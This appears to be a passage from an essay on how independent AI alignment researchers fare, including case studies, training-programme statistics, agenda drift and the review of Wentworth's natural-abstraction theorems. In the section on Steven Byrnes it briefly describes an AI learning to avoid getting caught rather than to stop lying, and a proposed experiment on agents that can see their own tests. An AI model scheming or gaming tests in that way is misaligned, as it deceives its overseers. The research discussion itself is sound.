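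In the funded project, Bailey and Joseph Bloom looked for something like goals inside a decision transformer, a network that learns to predict the moves of a system trained to do a task. They had meant to work together in Australia, but Bloom moved to Britain. Bailey struggled to put in the hours because he didn't know how to start. He often didn't ask for information he needed because he assumed a cleverer person could manage without it.

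Eventually they found an arrangement that worked. Bloom gave Bailey small engineering jobs that Bloom would otherwise have had to do later. To illustrate the benefit, Bailey supposed that Bloom could do five times as much research as he could in the same time, but only twice as much engineering. If so, two weeks of Bailey's engineering would save Bloom one week, in which Bloom could do as much research as Bailey would in five. They published a joint post in which almost all the analysis was Bloom's and many of the figures were made or improved by Bailey. Bailey then got a job with the UK government's AI task force, working on evaluations, which came far more naturally to him.

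Bloom helped here mainly by having a project large enough to include work that Bailey was good at, rather than by offering criticism. Someone working entirely alone has to choose the question, run the experiments, interpret them and write them up, so being bad at any one of these can make the project fail. This benefit of having colleagues is separate from having them catch mistakes, and a weekly call with a mentor wouldn't provide it.

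### People in the room

Some researchers seem to benefit from company even when nobody joins their project. Alex Altair's *My first year in AI alignment* describes 2022, when he moved from software engineering into theoretical research. He began with a four-week course project on what optimization is and was still working on it at the end of the year. He had no research partner or mentor, and nobody he regularly talked to about his work. He said he felt financially supported by the community but didn't name a funder.

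Altair had a lifelong attention problem, and the best remedy he found was to pay someone to sit beside him. He mostly hired graduate students at minimum wage, who did their own work and spent about a fifth of the time listening to him talk through his. Each extra hour of company gave him an extra hour of research. But he chose these people because they were sociable and had computer work to do, so while they could keep him working, they were poorly placed to tell him whether his project was worth a year of work.

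He got almost no feedback on his ideas. When he explained them, people rarely objected, but nobody said they could use them. He had published some posts about them, but expected the full series to take perhaps several more months. He wondered whether to release a shorter version.

Writing about his year got Altair some of the feedback he lacked. One reader had enjoyed the posts so far and wanted more. Another had separately started trying to make sense of optimization, partly out of frustration with the existing material, and expected to drop the project within weeks. This reader suggested that sharing unfinished work could save other people time. Altair replied that such comments gave him a better idea of how valuable the work might be. The two had been covering similar ground without comparing notes, a small example of what researchers lose when they don't share their work.

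Bart Bussmann's two-month trial, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, went better. He picked an open problem, worked on it for a week or two, and kept track of how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made. He spent the first month at home and the second at a desk in a local effective altruism office, and said the move helped a lot. The people around him made him take breaks, listened to his frustrations and gave him quick feedback. This is a fairer comparison than Lucassen's because he worked independently on the same grant in both months. But he had a month's practice by the time he moved, and he didn't measure his output in either place.

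Bussmann loved the work and found it easier to start contributing than he had expected. Running experiments was quicker than he had thought, but deciding what to do next and writing up took much longer. He did publish the reflection he had promised the fund. Having a desk among friendly people improved his working days but didn't give him an income. He failed to get his next grant and signed up to deliver food while he looked for another.

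Another independent researcher said in a LessWrong comment that he wrote meeting notes for imaginary colleagues, including a manager and an outsider who wouldn't assume the project was worth continuing, and sometimes had GPT-4 play their parts. This probably helps a researcher remember to ask awkward questions, but it's less likely to produce an objection that neither the researcher nor the model could think of.

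### A team that got stuck

The start of Lucassen's story also fits poorly with blaming solitude, because the MIRI project he left had been a team project. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discussed the project publicly, and other team members later joined the conversation. Kwa had been on the project for a year, full-time until March 2023 and then quarter-time.

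Six people worked on it at various times, with some guidance from Nate Soares of MIRI. They began with what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", the possibility that an AI system's abilities will extend to new situations where the methods that kept it safe no longer work. Over time they moved towards a theory of idealised goal-directed thinking. They usually examined a problem, decided it was either intractable or not what they wanted, and abandoned it after a few days to a few months. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output and said they had "a severe lack of feedback loops".

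Their meetings with Soares may have been part of the reason. He saw them for about four hours a day during one week in six, or more than three hours a week on average. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him. By the earlier calculation, meeting every six weeks should waste an average of three weeks when a project has a fatal flaw, but Barnett thought they often lost several months on things Soares didn't consider promising.

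The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a flaw communicates it, but this often didn't happen here. Kwa found Soares hard to understand. He also said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, which discouraged the team from disagreeing with him. Kwa worked on and off for a few months on two side projects that they had thought of together before learning that Soares had never been very excited about either.

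The team was also isolated from other researchers. Its members worried that their ideas might help AI companies build more powerful systems, and they needed Soares's approval to share anything that came from him. Most of their thinking drew on his, so they would have had to trace where each idea came from before discussing it, and this made them reluctant to share anything. When they eventually described the work to an experienced outsider, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. None of the team had much research experience, so working with each other was no substitute for talking to someone experienced.

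Other members remembered the year differently. Gillen, who joined in May, said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Vivek Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he had started around June, and said he wouldn't have found it without Soares. Soares recalled that he had been happy to give the group money but reluctant to give it much attention, and that everyone had grudgingly settled for occasional meetings.

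Gillen also gave an example of useful criticism from a colleague. He had sketched a simple agent whose goal would keep its meaning as the agent learned more about the world. Barnett noticed that the agent seemed unable to plan to gather evidence. Fixing this led them to a harder problem, how an agent can model its own future planning, and to a better understanding of why earlier researchers had worked on it. They discovered nothing new to the field, but Gillen learned much more than he would have if Barnett had missed the flaw.

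### Solitude or slow questions

Kwa's experience suggests that the difficulty may lie partly in the questions. Some give an early sign of error, because an experiment fails or a program crashes. Others let a person think for months without finding out that anything is wrong. Sorting the cases by both company and question gives a rough picture:

| | Few early signs of error | Earlier signs of error |
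| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly alone | Lucassen in autumn 2023: no public summary. Altair: series of posts unfinished after a year | Bussmann: a favourable trial. Bailey after his sprint partner left: gave up within days |
| With colleagues | The MIRI team: many abandoned directions and disappointing output | Lucassen at ARENA and SPAR: a prototype, a post and a paper. Bailey and Bloom: a joint post |

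People with slow questions got stuck whether or not they had colleagues. Those with quicker questions all published something when they had colleagues, but had mixed results when they worked alone. Lucassen appears in three of the four groups, and he got his best results only when he had both colleagues and a question he could test.

These are only a handful of cases, and the sorting relies partly on hindsight. A question that led to a paper looks like one that gave good feedback, while a similar question that led nowhere might have gone in the left-hand column. Still, it is hard to explain the MIRI team if the main cause of failure is solitude, or Bailey's sprint if the main cause is slow questions.

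The two causes probably make each other worse. A researcher can find her own mistake if an experiment can reveal it, but otherwise she needs another person to see it, and for a vague theoretical question that person has to be unusually good. Expert critics are therefore most valuable on vague theoretical questions, where fellow beginners help least. A funder with few mentors might do better to send them to solo theorists than to people building software tools.

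A researcher can sometimes find a faster way to answer a slow question. Gillen found that most flaws in his models looked small until he worked through a tiny concrete version on paper. Balesni and Lucassen did something similar with code in a weekend. Kwa thought people who wanted to get better at clarifying confused problems should pick ones where they would succeed at least half the time.

But choosing only questions with quick answers can mean neglecting more important ones. Kwa's impression was that an average author at a machine learning conference who met a problem like MIRI's would give up and do something else that would yield a paper, which would look excellent in a count of write-ups. Raemon, one of the people questioning him, raised the familiar worry that discouraged theorists end up in capabilities research. Gillen wanted to stay with the confusing problems because so few people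 were working on them. If those problems matter most, the comparison that favours quick questions uses the wrong measure.

The choice of question also affects who is left working alone on theory. The commenter with the imaginary colleagues predicted that people who find it hard to work without feedback will move to experimental subjects such as interpretability, which one person can study on a small scale with existing tools. The remaining solo theorists would tend to be the people who mind the lack of feedback least. Altair, who said he didn't care much about status or making his work legible to others, may be one of them. Such people may be happier alone, but their mistakes are no easier to find.

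### What mentored programmes report

Training programmes could in principle provide data on more researchers. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and in an analysis of the results, about 68 of 106 respondents (64%) reported at least one publication since the programme. The rate was about 77% for cohorts up to 7.1 and 36% for the two newest, whose members had had less time to publish. The analysis counted missing answers as "no".

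The survey had 123 respondents, including some from early cohorts that the table of results leaves out. Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, according to the analysis, which gives no response rate. MATS counted 446 fellows over four years when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. If all of them had received the survey, 28% would have replied, and the 68 who reported a publication would be 15% of the total. The true share who published is surely higher, since some of them will have ignored the survey, but these figures don't show how much higher.

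A narrower figure comes closer to measuring unfinished projects. MATS reported that 75% of the 36 participants in the four-month extension that followed its main programme in 2024 published results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. That sounds much better than the record of solo grantees described earlier, but people chosen as strictly as MATS participants would probably publish a lot wherever they worked. Those in the extension had already been through MATS once, and the programme now makes offers to only around 5% of applicants (about 120 of some 2,200 for summer 2026).

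MATS also gives people nearly everything that a solo researcher might lack. In summer 2026 each fellow received a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, a mentor, a research manager and a cohort of peers. Even if the programme greatly increased the number of finished projects, its results wouldn't show which of these mattered. MATS's 2024 alumni analysis reported that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Money evidently wasn't the main attraction for them, though people who can afford three months without pay are unusual.

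MATS already has the data for a better test. In 2026 it ranked applicants on its experimental track by a numerical score and let roughly the top 600 apply to mentors. People just above and just below that line must have been nearly equal in ability, as far as the score could measure it. Two years later, MATS could compare what the two groups had published. Only some of those above the line won places, so the difference would understate the programme's effect, but it would be much stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied alumni. However, it would measure the effect of the whole programme rather than the effect of having colleagues.

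ARENA surveys its participants before and after the course, and all 26 people who finished in June 2026 took part. On average, they rated their skill at evaluating language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after. They guessed that learning the whole curriculum unsupervised would have taken them 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. One said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. This fits with Altair's hired companions and Bussmann's office desk.

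These are participants' own estimates, made at the end of a month that most of them had greatly enjoyed, and ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants. A programme could easily get too much credit. For example, six ARENA participants had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but the organisers point out that all six had their offers before the course began.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) surveyed participants, tracked their careers, and estimated that 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp's organisers commissioned the study. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, although Holton carried out the investigation independently. Like the earlier check on upskilling grantees, the estimate gives little evidence of whether anyone finished a project.

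More recent figures for the camp are less detailed. The 2026 edition ran 27 projects, with about ten hours' work a week and weekly team meetings. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, credits alumni with founding 10 organisations and getting 43 jobs in AI safety, but doesn't give the number of alumni or a method. AI Safety Camp's project-by-project list of outputs from its 2025 edition is more useful for counting write-ups.

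### Who writes a retrospective

The personal accounts are much more detailed than these statistics, but their writers selected themselves. Lucassen and Bailey had found jobs in the field by the time they wrote. Altair was increasingly committed to alignment research, Bussmann wanted to continue, and Kwa was looking for his next project. Someone who got stuck alone, felt ashamed and went back to an old career has little reason to tell strangers about it. rmoehn did write publicly when he left, which makes his account of Kagoshima especially valuable, but few others seem to have done the same.

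This selection probably makes working with colleagues look better than it is. Imagine 100 researchers who get stuck alone and then join a course, which revives 20 of them and does nothing for the other 80. If one in four of the revived and one in 40 of the rest write about it, readers will find seven accounts, five of which credit the course. People who recovered alone are missing too, because getting stuck and later recovering doesn't make much of a story. We also hear little from people whose solo projects went smoothly, which would make working alone look worse than it is.

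Chance also affects which accounts people find. Lucassen wrote his to collect his thoughts, for no particular audience, and posted it on LessWrong only later, after remembering that three people had told him they liked it. Kwa gave his because two other LessWrong users asked him questions. Whether a person gives an account is less likely to depend on having a good outcome to report when somebody else requests it.

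Kwa's account has the further advantage that three teammates and Soares added their own versions, so readers can see that people on the same failed project disagreed about how bad it was and why. A solo researcher usually has nobody who saw enough of her work to correct her if she blames isolation when the real problem was a hopeless question. A funder could partly make up for this by asking every grantee the same few questions at the start, middle and end of the grant, including who had commented on the work in the past month. The most useful answers would come from people who then left quietly, because they almost never write retrospectives.

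## Whether solo agendas become too private for others to assess

Some researchers post every few weeks for years, and outsiders still can't tell whether the work is any good. They would seem successful if judged by the number of write-ups. Daniel Eth's warning about research that becomes detached from its field applies to them, and their work may become detached through a series of steps that each seem sensible.

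### How an agenda drifts

Someone with a new idea usually needs a name for it. Suppose a theorist wants to know when an AI system will keep its goals as it learns. She notices that existing terms don't distinguish between two cases, so she coins a word for each. Her second post uses both words to define a third. To understand her tenth post, a newcomer would have to read the other nine, and most people with their own research won't do that.

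Sceptical readers are more likely to give up than sympathetic ones. Suppose 200 people read the first post, half of them sceptics, and each later post keeps 90% of the sympathetic readers but only 60% of the sceptics. After five more posts, about 59 sympathetic readers and eight sceptics remain. After ten, there are about 35 sympathetic readers and probably no sceptics. The comments have become friendlier and better informed, so the researcher may think she has won people over. When she next applies for a grant, the funder asks people who know her work well, all of whom are among the 35 remaining sympathetic readers.

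Rewriting the whole agenda for newcomers would take her months and produce nothing new. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave praised Adam Shimi for doing this kind of work on other people's ideas, and thought that academia and the big AI companies rewarded it too little. Gleave also said that slippery language was common in AI safety and often led to confusion. He doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition of goal-directedness that everybody accepted, but expected the attempt to expose unstated assumptions.

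### Telling drift from originality

For the first year or two, an original agenda looks the same as a drifting one because both have unfamiliar terms and few readers. After that, an outsider can look for clearer warning signs: nobody outside the researcher's circle uses the terms, the agenda makes no prediction that could fail, or no other competent person could continue the work.

Each of these signs can mislead. A term can spread without becoming clear. Nate Soares's phrase "sharp left turn" caught on among alignment researchers, but *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a critical essay from 2026, says that some accounts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the idea although its advocates have specified it poorly. A lack of predictions is also hard to interpret when the subject is a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* says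 that experimental alignment research looks like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, whereas people evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which is a much weaker check.

The critical essay is about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Its author had studied French philosophy and found the field uncannily similar to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who built a new vocabulary on Freud's and added symbols and equations. Working through such a system can be fun and using its terms can feel clever, but neither shows that the system describes anything real. One example is Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries", which starts with an employee keeping work separate from private life and later defines boundaries formally using Markov blankets, a tool from probability theory. The author liked the idea but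 worried that the mathematics made it seem more precise than was justified.

Several commenters disagreed with the essay. One said that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, so researchers need theories that reach beyond current systems, even if most attempts fail. Another listed researchers whose work didn't fit the description, and a third thought the essay criticised the field both for too little rigour and for too much. The author conceded that the examples could have been better but said the main complaint was about theorists who don't state their assumptions.

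A commenter who had given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo made a more specific criticism. They had the impression that the research programmes were "proceeding fairly independently" and that the field had no good way to build on progress. They reasoned that if the mathematics covers any agent, researchers should be able to test whether a language model follows a particular decision theory, or whether it has learned the abstractions that John Wentworth's hypothesis predicts. They wondered why so few people had tried this since 2022, and thought either a success or a clear explanation of the failure would be interesting.

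That commenter had considered turning the slides into a full post, but was intimidated by how the people they criticised might react, so they left the criticism in a comment. Sceptics who are still interested in a theorist's work can drop out of the readership to avoid an argument. The theorist would then see less disagreement than there is.

### Whether separate visions add up

In 2023 Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them couldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his view, each talented newcomer with a vision sets off in a new direction. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano gained nothing from each other's programmes, and that adding Wentworth, Shimi or the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy didn't speed up the others. He allowed for exceptions, such as a collaborator who seemed to help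 Kosoy, and guessed that good support might double one visionary's speed. He had tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, but none had worked.

Soares thought this was a healthy way to build a field, because the range of possible approaches is huge and people's intuitions differ. But it also worried him, because if every vision took exactly 30 years to succeed, adding visionaries wouldn't bring the solution any closer.

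Much of the discussion was about that assumption. One commenter suggested that success might be equally likely to arrive at any time, in which case separate projects would work as well as perfect stacking. Another pointed out that more people help less if every project needs some minimum amount of time. The difference is large even when a lone researcher would always take 30 years on average:

| How long each path takes | One researcher | Five researchers on separate paths |
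| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| At least 20 years, after which success can come at any time | 30 years | 22 years |
| Success can come at any time from the start | 30 years | 6 years |

The last row gives the strongest support for letting researchers pursue their own agendas, but it depends on others recognising the first success. If three of the five agendas have drifted so far that nobody else could tell whether they had succeeded, the expected wait for a usable success rises from six years to 15.

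Another objection is that even failed visions help, because a newcomer who reads what others have tried can skip many bad ideas and choose a better starting point. This is plausible, and probably the main way that separate agendas help each other, but it has the same problem, since it works only if the newcomer can understand what the earlier researchers wrote.

Some commenters blamed the culture. One said that a university researcher who reinvents an existing idea usually can't publish it, whereas on LessWrong reinvention is more fun and gets more votes. This commenter thought alignment researchers could have understood agency several years sooner by building on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. But another commenter had met many people with their own research ideas who felt they had to fit someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid. If that is common, funders may be losing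 original work while also supporting isolated agendas.

Soares's claim also applies to researchers who don't work alone. Two of his five examples, Yudkowsky and Christiano, had founded organisations around their ideas (MIRI and the Alignment Research Center). Working alone may make the problem worse, because an employee usually has to explain a new term to at least one colleague. But even Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI found it difficult to discuss its work with outsiders.

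Researchers whose agendas don't combine can still read each other's work, point out mistakes and agree on what would count as success, so their agendas need not be private. A good test, proposed by one commenter, is to ask what an elementary textbook by all the leading alignment researchers would contain. If they could write only a few pages together, the field would have a more serious problem than a lack of teamwork.

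### Steven Byrnes and his glossary

Steven Byrnes works on aligning AI that would learn roughly the way a human brain does. In a review of 2025, he mentioned a glossary of terms and concepts that he had made up or started using that year and now found indispensable. At first glance, that sounds like drift, so the other signs are worth checking.

Byrnes's circumstances are better than most solo researchers'. Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* describes him as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, and he says Astera and Jed McCaleb have supported his research since August 2022. He also mentions a coworker, so he doesn't fit the definition of an independent researcher used here, though he seems to choose his own questions. Astera refuses to spend any time or money on journal publications, so a shortage of journal articles would not be a sign of drift in his case.

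The glossary, *Reward Function Design*, is about the code that tells a learning system how well it is doing. It collects five ways of thinking that Byrnes says are not widely used in research on such code. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the system does, not on what it is thinking. He argues that an AI can't tell being punished for lying from being punished for getting caught, so it will probably learn to avoid getting caught. A newcomer can follow that argument and disagree with it. Other terms, such as "generalization upstream of the reward signals", are harder, but he explains this one with an example. If you see a big spider and close your eyes, you don't feel better, because the thought of the spider is unpleasant too. Some of the glossary isn't private, since other AI researchers also use the terms "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization".

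Other people have started to use Byrnes's vocabulary, at least in comments. One reader compared two posts on safe goals with his ideas and used his term "over-sculpted" to describe the kind of AI the posts required. Byrnes replied that the posts were mostly about what an AI should want, not about the code that would make it want that, but added that he might have misunderstood them and should perhaps read them more carefully. A reader of the companion essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, thought the glossary was also relevant to language models, although Byrnes is mainly concerned with a different kind of AI.

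Byrnes's prediction that "behaviorist" rewards will eventually produce scheming AI is hard to test directly, because it mostly concerns systems that nobody has built. But one reader proposed two follow-up projects and described them as deliberately not "Do what Steve does". The first would train simple agents that sometimes see information they aren't supposed to use, like a coding agent that can see the tests for its own program. Researchers could vary the rewards and measure how quickly each version learned to misbehave. If rewards based on the agent's thoughts made no difference, that would count against Byrnes's prediction. The proposal shows that someone else can design an experiment using his terms, but it is only a plan.

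Byrnes also invites correction. His coworker Seth Herd found a serious mistake in an early draft, which led to a complete rewrite, and another reader's sceptical questions led Byrnes to write two new posts. He wasn't sure he still agreed with everything in one of his posts from 2025, and thought both of his rough plans for alignment had severe problems. He wrote that his theory of human social instincts needed experimental data to support the "armchair hypothesizing". In the review, he asked anyone who thought he should spend 2026 differently to make the case.

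This suggests that his agenda has more outside contact than the remark about the glossary implies, but most of that contact is with people who already read him. His test readers include Jeremy Gillen, formerly of Kwa's team, and Linda Linsefors of AI Safety Camp, which shows how small the pool is. He also measured his progress in 2025 partly by a list of things he thought he had learned, which somebody who rejected his starting point might not count. A paper by a critic who had used the glossary to get a result would be much better evidence.

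### Abram Demski's project update

In January 2026, Abram Demski, who studies decision theory and agent foundations with funding from grants and donations, posted a report on his 2025 work, mainly because Manifund had nudged him for one. He had published two papers through ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research. Both are about trust, including whether an agent can trust its future self. The first treated actions that change the agent as a special class with known and certain effects, while the second allowed that any action might disrupt the agent's thinking. Demski called this an incremental improvement, and a reader can see which assumption changed.

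Other people had also joined Demski's work. He ran an AI Safety Camp project with four newcomers, two of whom became co-authors of the first paper. He had drafted it before they started, so their co-authorship shows that they understood it well enough to contribute, but not that they could have taken it further alone. The project's weekly meetings continued afterwards, open to anyone who asked. Someone had offered to try experiments based on his more practical ideas. Much of his hope for 2026 came from researcher Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which is a small example of stacking.

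Demski's update gives an outsider more to check than Byrnes's remark about a glossary, though this partly reflects what each chose to report. How much a conference paper tells an outsider also depends on the conference. Wentworth has praised ILIAD as one of the few places where alignment research is going in the right direction, and people who agree with him are more likely to attend. Its reviewers may be very good at finding mistakes in proofs, but they probably share the authors' belief that the subject matters.

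Practical problems can also keep researchers from explaining their agendas. Demski recorded most of the meetings so that he could publish videos explaining his research, but he disliked listening to himself and found the editing hard. Two videos were online when he posted the update. A funder could have solved that problem by paying an editor.

### What funders can judge

All but two of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave Wentworth's 2021 funding application the maximum score, and one of those two didn't score it. Such strong support for an unusual agenda shows that a solo researcher can convince people outside a tiny circle.

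Evan Hubinger's reasons for the grant were less reassuring. He named himself, Scott Garrabrant and Demski as people who also thought highly of Wentworth, and said MIRI researchers seemed like a good group to judge work on agent foundations. They were probably the most competent judges available, but they were also unusually likely to think agent foundations was worth doing. Demski vouched for Wentworth in 2021, and Wentworth later praised the conference where Demski published. This isn't improper, and it may be unavoidable in such a small field, but outsiders should not treat the two endorsements as independent.

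The fund sometimes backed research that one of its managers doubted. Hubinger suspected that the safety guarantees in a paper by Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, would not hold in modern neural networks, but he supported a $3,273 grant to someone who wanted to build on it, partly because of Cohen's record. Zhang and colleagues described a similar policy in the March 2024 report, in which the managers leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very excited and the others were neutral. Because applicants need to convince only one manager, this policy helps original researchers whom a committee would reject, but also those who have drifted.

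Funders can struggle to assess an agenda even when it hasn't drifted. Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months to build language model tools, and the same report connected his grant with the independent work on sparse autoencoders that a senior researcher rated far below Anthropic's. The independent work and Anthropic's came out at around the same time, so the method was not private. But Linchuan Zhang found the senior researcher's objection plausible but not fully convincing, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to settle it. He believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers to continue their interpretability work. If so, an organisation with its own experts thought the researchers were good, which is probably more informative than a fund manager's opinion.

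Zhang's difficulty was about how much a result was worth, whereas with a drifted agenda a funder may not know whether there is a result. An outside reader can help with both. In 2021, the fund asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who was not one of its managers, to look at the proposal for an anonymous $33,000 grant, and he thought it was "pretty solid". A funder worried about drift could go further and pay a competent stranger to spend two weeks trying to continue the work, which would cost about $2,700 at the rate of Sviatoslav Chalnev's grant. If the stranger got nowhere, the explanation might be drift, bad writing or a hard problem, so one failure shouldn't end a grant. A success would be strong evidence that the agenda made sense to someone other than its author.

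### When a whole community drifts

Outside readers are less useful if they share the researcher's assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers, funders and AI companies' employees often know each other socially and move between the same organisations. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team called Dovetail, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. New members of the Alignment Forum have to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

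These connections save time, but they make agreement between reviewers less informative. Suppose half of all agendas are sound, and each reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. If four reviewers independently approve an agenda, the chance that it is sound is over 99%. If the four share the same assumptions and always reach the same verdict, the chance is only 80%, the same as with one reviewer. The real figure for an application like Wentworth's must lie somewhere in between, since the managers had different jobs but knew some of the same people.

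David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That attitude would be a clear warning in a solo researcher, but a group of 50 who share it can feel like a healthy research community. Some specialists in language processing said that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods.

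Krueger is less of an outsider than he sounds, because the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $200,000 in 2021 for students and computing at his new lab in Cambridge. It is hard to find anyone who knows the field well enough to criticise it and has no connection to its funders.

Complete outsiders have misjudged alignment research too. According to Krueger, most academics regarded it as "very fringe" until quite recently, and many of their students now want to work on it. Conference review takes at least three months, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. So a lack of academic interest in a solo agenda, like praise from friends, is weak evidence of whether it has drifted.

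Alignment researchers also disagree with each other more than talk of a bubble suggests. Byrnes thinks practically everyone in the field believes many of the others are making things worse. In one argument about whether most mainstream alignment research was worthless, a theorist said that hardly anyone understood the main obstacles to alignment. When an organiser of ILIAD replied that people in the criticised fields understood them very well, the theorist answered, "I don't believe you." If each camp thinks the other can't judge its work, a funder outside both gets little help from asking them.

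Results that both sides can check would help more. Adam Shai, who also disagreed with much of the mainstream approach, thought critics should test their ideas on a concrete model or experiment, partly because people easily fool themselves with beautiful theories. A theorist may be years away from such a test, but she could already write down, in ordinary words, one thing she expects researchers to find in a trained network but her critics don't. People who have never read her other posts could then tell if she was wrong.

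## Whether errors in solo work go unnoticed

Private terminology makes an agenda harder to check, but even a clear post needs a reader with the skill and time to look for mistakes. People in organisations publish errors too, so the useful comparison with independent researchers is what share of each group's errors someone finds, and how soon.

### The checks available to someone working alone

A solo researcher can get at least five kinds of check. The times below are rough estimates.

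| Check | Time before the author hears back | What it can catch | What it often misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft sent to a peer | Days or weeks | Gaps in the argument, before anyone relies on it | Assumptions that the peer shares |
| Forum comments | Hours to years | Whatever happens to interest a reader | Details that take hours to check |
| Conference review | Three months or more | Unclear claims, weak experiments, neglected earlier work | Bugs that show up only when someone runs the code |
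| Replication, or building on the result | Weeks to years | Bugs and false theorems | Errors in results that nobody wants to use |
| Formal proof | Weeks to years | Any invalid step | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

A coworker found a mistake in one of Steven Byrnes's drafts, so it never misled readers. But in his review of 2025, Byrnes listed an important correction to a post he had published in 2024 on what makes people like and admire each other. That correction came without formal review, which suggests that informal checking can work, but readers had been able to rely on the uncorrected post since 2024.

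Forum comments are the easiest check to get and the least dependable. One commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* predicted that volunteer reviews wouldn't engage well with details. The commenter thought that existing comments seldom did, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper. Another researcher, who wanted more reviewing in the field, said that four months counted as a good turnaround at conferences and that few conference reviewers were experts in alignment.

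### The review of natural abstractions

In March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published an unusually thorough outside check of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* restates his main claims, gives full proofs of two theorems and criticises the agenda. Wentworth met the three researchers and saw a draft.

One of those theorems comes from his post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. A toaster's temperature, for example, affects the air next to it, which affects the next layer of air, and so on. Each layer contains at most as much information about the toaster as the layer before it. The amount of information never rises and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth argued that the information that survives must depend on some quantity that stays exactly the same from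 one layer to the next. For a sealed box of gas, such quantities would include its energy and the number of molecules.

Wentworth also made a stronger claim, that for most physical systems the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. He called this "basically proven", but noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues agreed that such low-dimensional summaries exist in our universe, but objected that the theorems didn't show that the summaries were small. In an invented example where every layer copies a million unrelated numbers perfectly, all the information survives, but the summary is as large as the original.

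The reviewers found other gaps. The theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, but people use most abstractions nearby. You can see how fast a gear is turning from a few feet away, but from another galaxy that information is lost in the noise. The definitions also depend on how you describe a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, you can learn something about one's position from the other's. But if you describe the same pair by their midpoint and the distance between them, the shared information can disappear.

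Wentworth had also made mistakes in proofs, and he told the reviewers about them himself. The first theorem in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, from February 2022, had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. A proof he had mentioned in a 2022 update had failed too, and he now thought the statement was 80% likely to be wrong. The review made these errors public 13 months after the February post, but Wentworth already knew about them.

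In his reply Wentworth accepted much of the criticism and said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim basically proven. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that conserved quantities would give a small summary, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general. But he defended his informal style, because he didn't want to add formal detail until he knew which detail was right, and he thought academia pushed people to make work defensible at the expense of finding the truth. He also disagreed about the choice of description, because he expected the local structure of physics to favour some descriptions strongly. Later in the exchange he conceded that finite distances had proved harder than he expected.

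Criticism worked well here, but it came late. The two theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone fully formalised them. Wentworth had written in the February post that he was "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", and the reviewers pointed out that none had. Forum readers had noticed some of the problems. One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics close to tautological and noted that the proof assumed information stops leaking completely, when it might only leak more and more slowly. Lang worked through a careful version for simple cases in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. Another researcher had studied Wentworth's work the year before and found the technical ideas oversold, but published this view only in late March 2023, as a rough review, after giving up on writing a better one.

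The delay mattered to newcomers. One of the three reviewers later said that many junior researchers had been excited about natural abstractions and that some had been too optimistic about the progress. He still stood by the criticisms but wasn't sure how useful the review had been, mainly because people were by then discussing the agenda less.

### A theorem that lasted eight weeks

Wentworth's next documented error was found much faster. On 21 August 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which presented a theorem about two observations that give nearly the same information about a hidden quantity, such as two thermometer readings of a room's temperature. They claimed to prove that if you discard the hidden value and draw a new one using only one of the readings, the new value will fit the observations almost as well, with an error at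 most about nine times as large.

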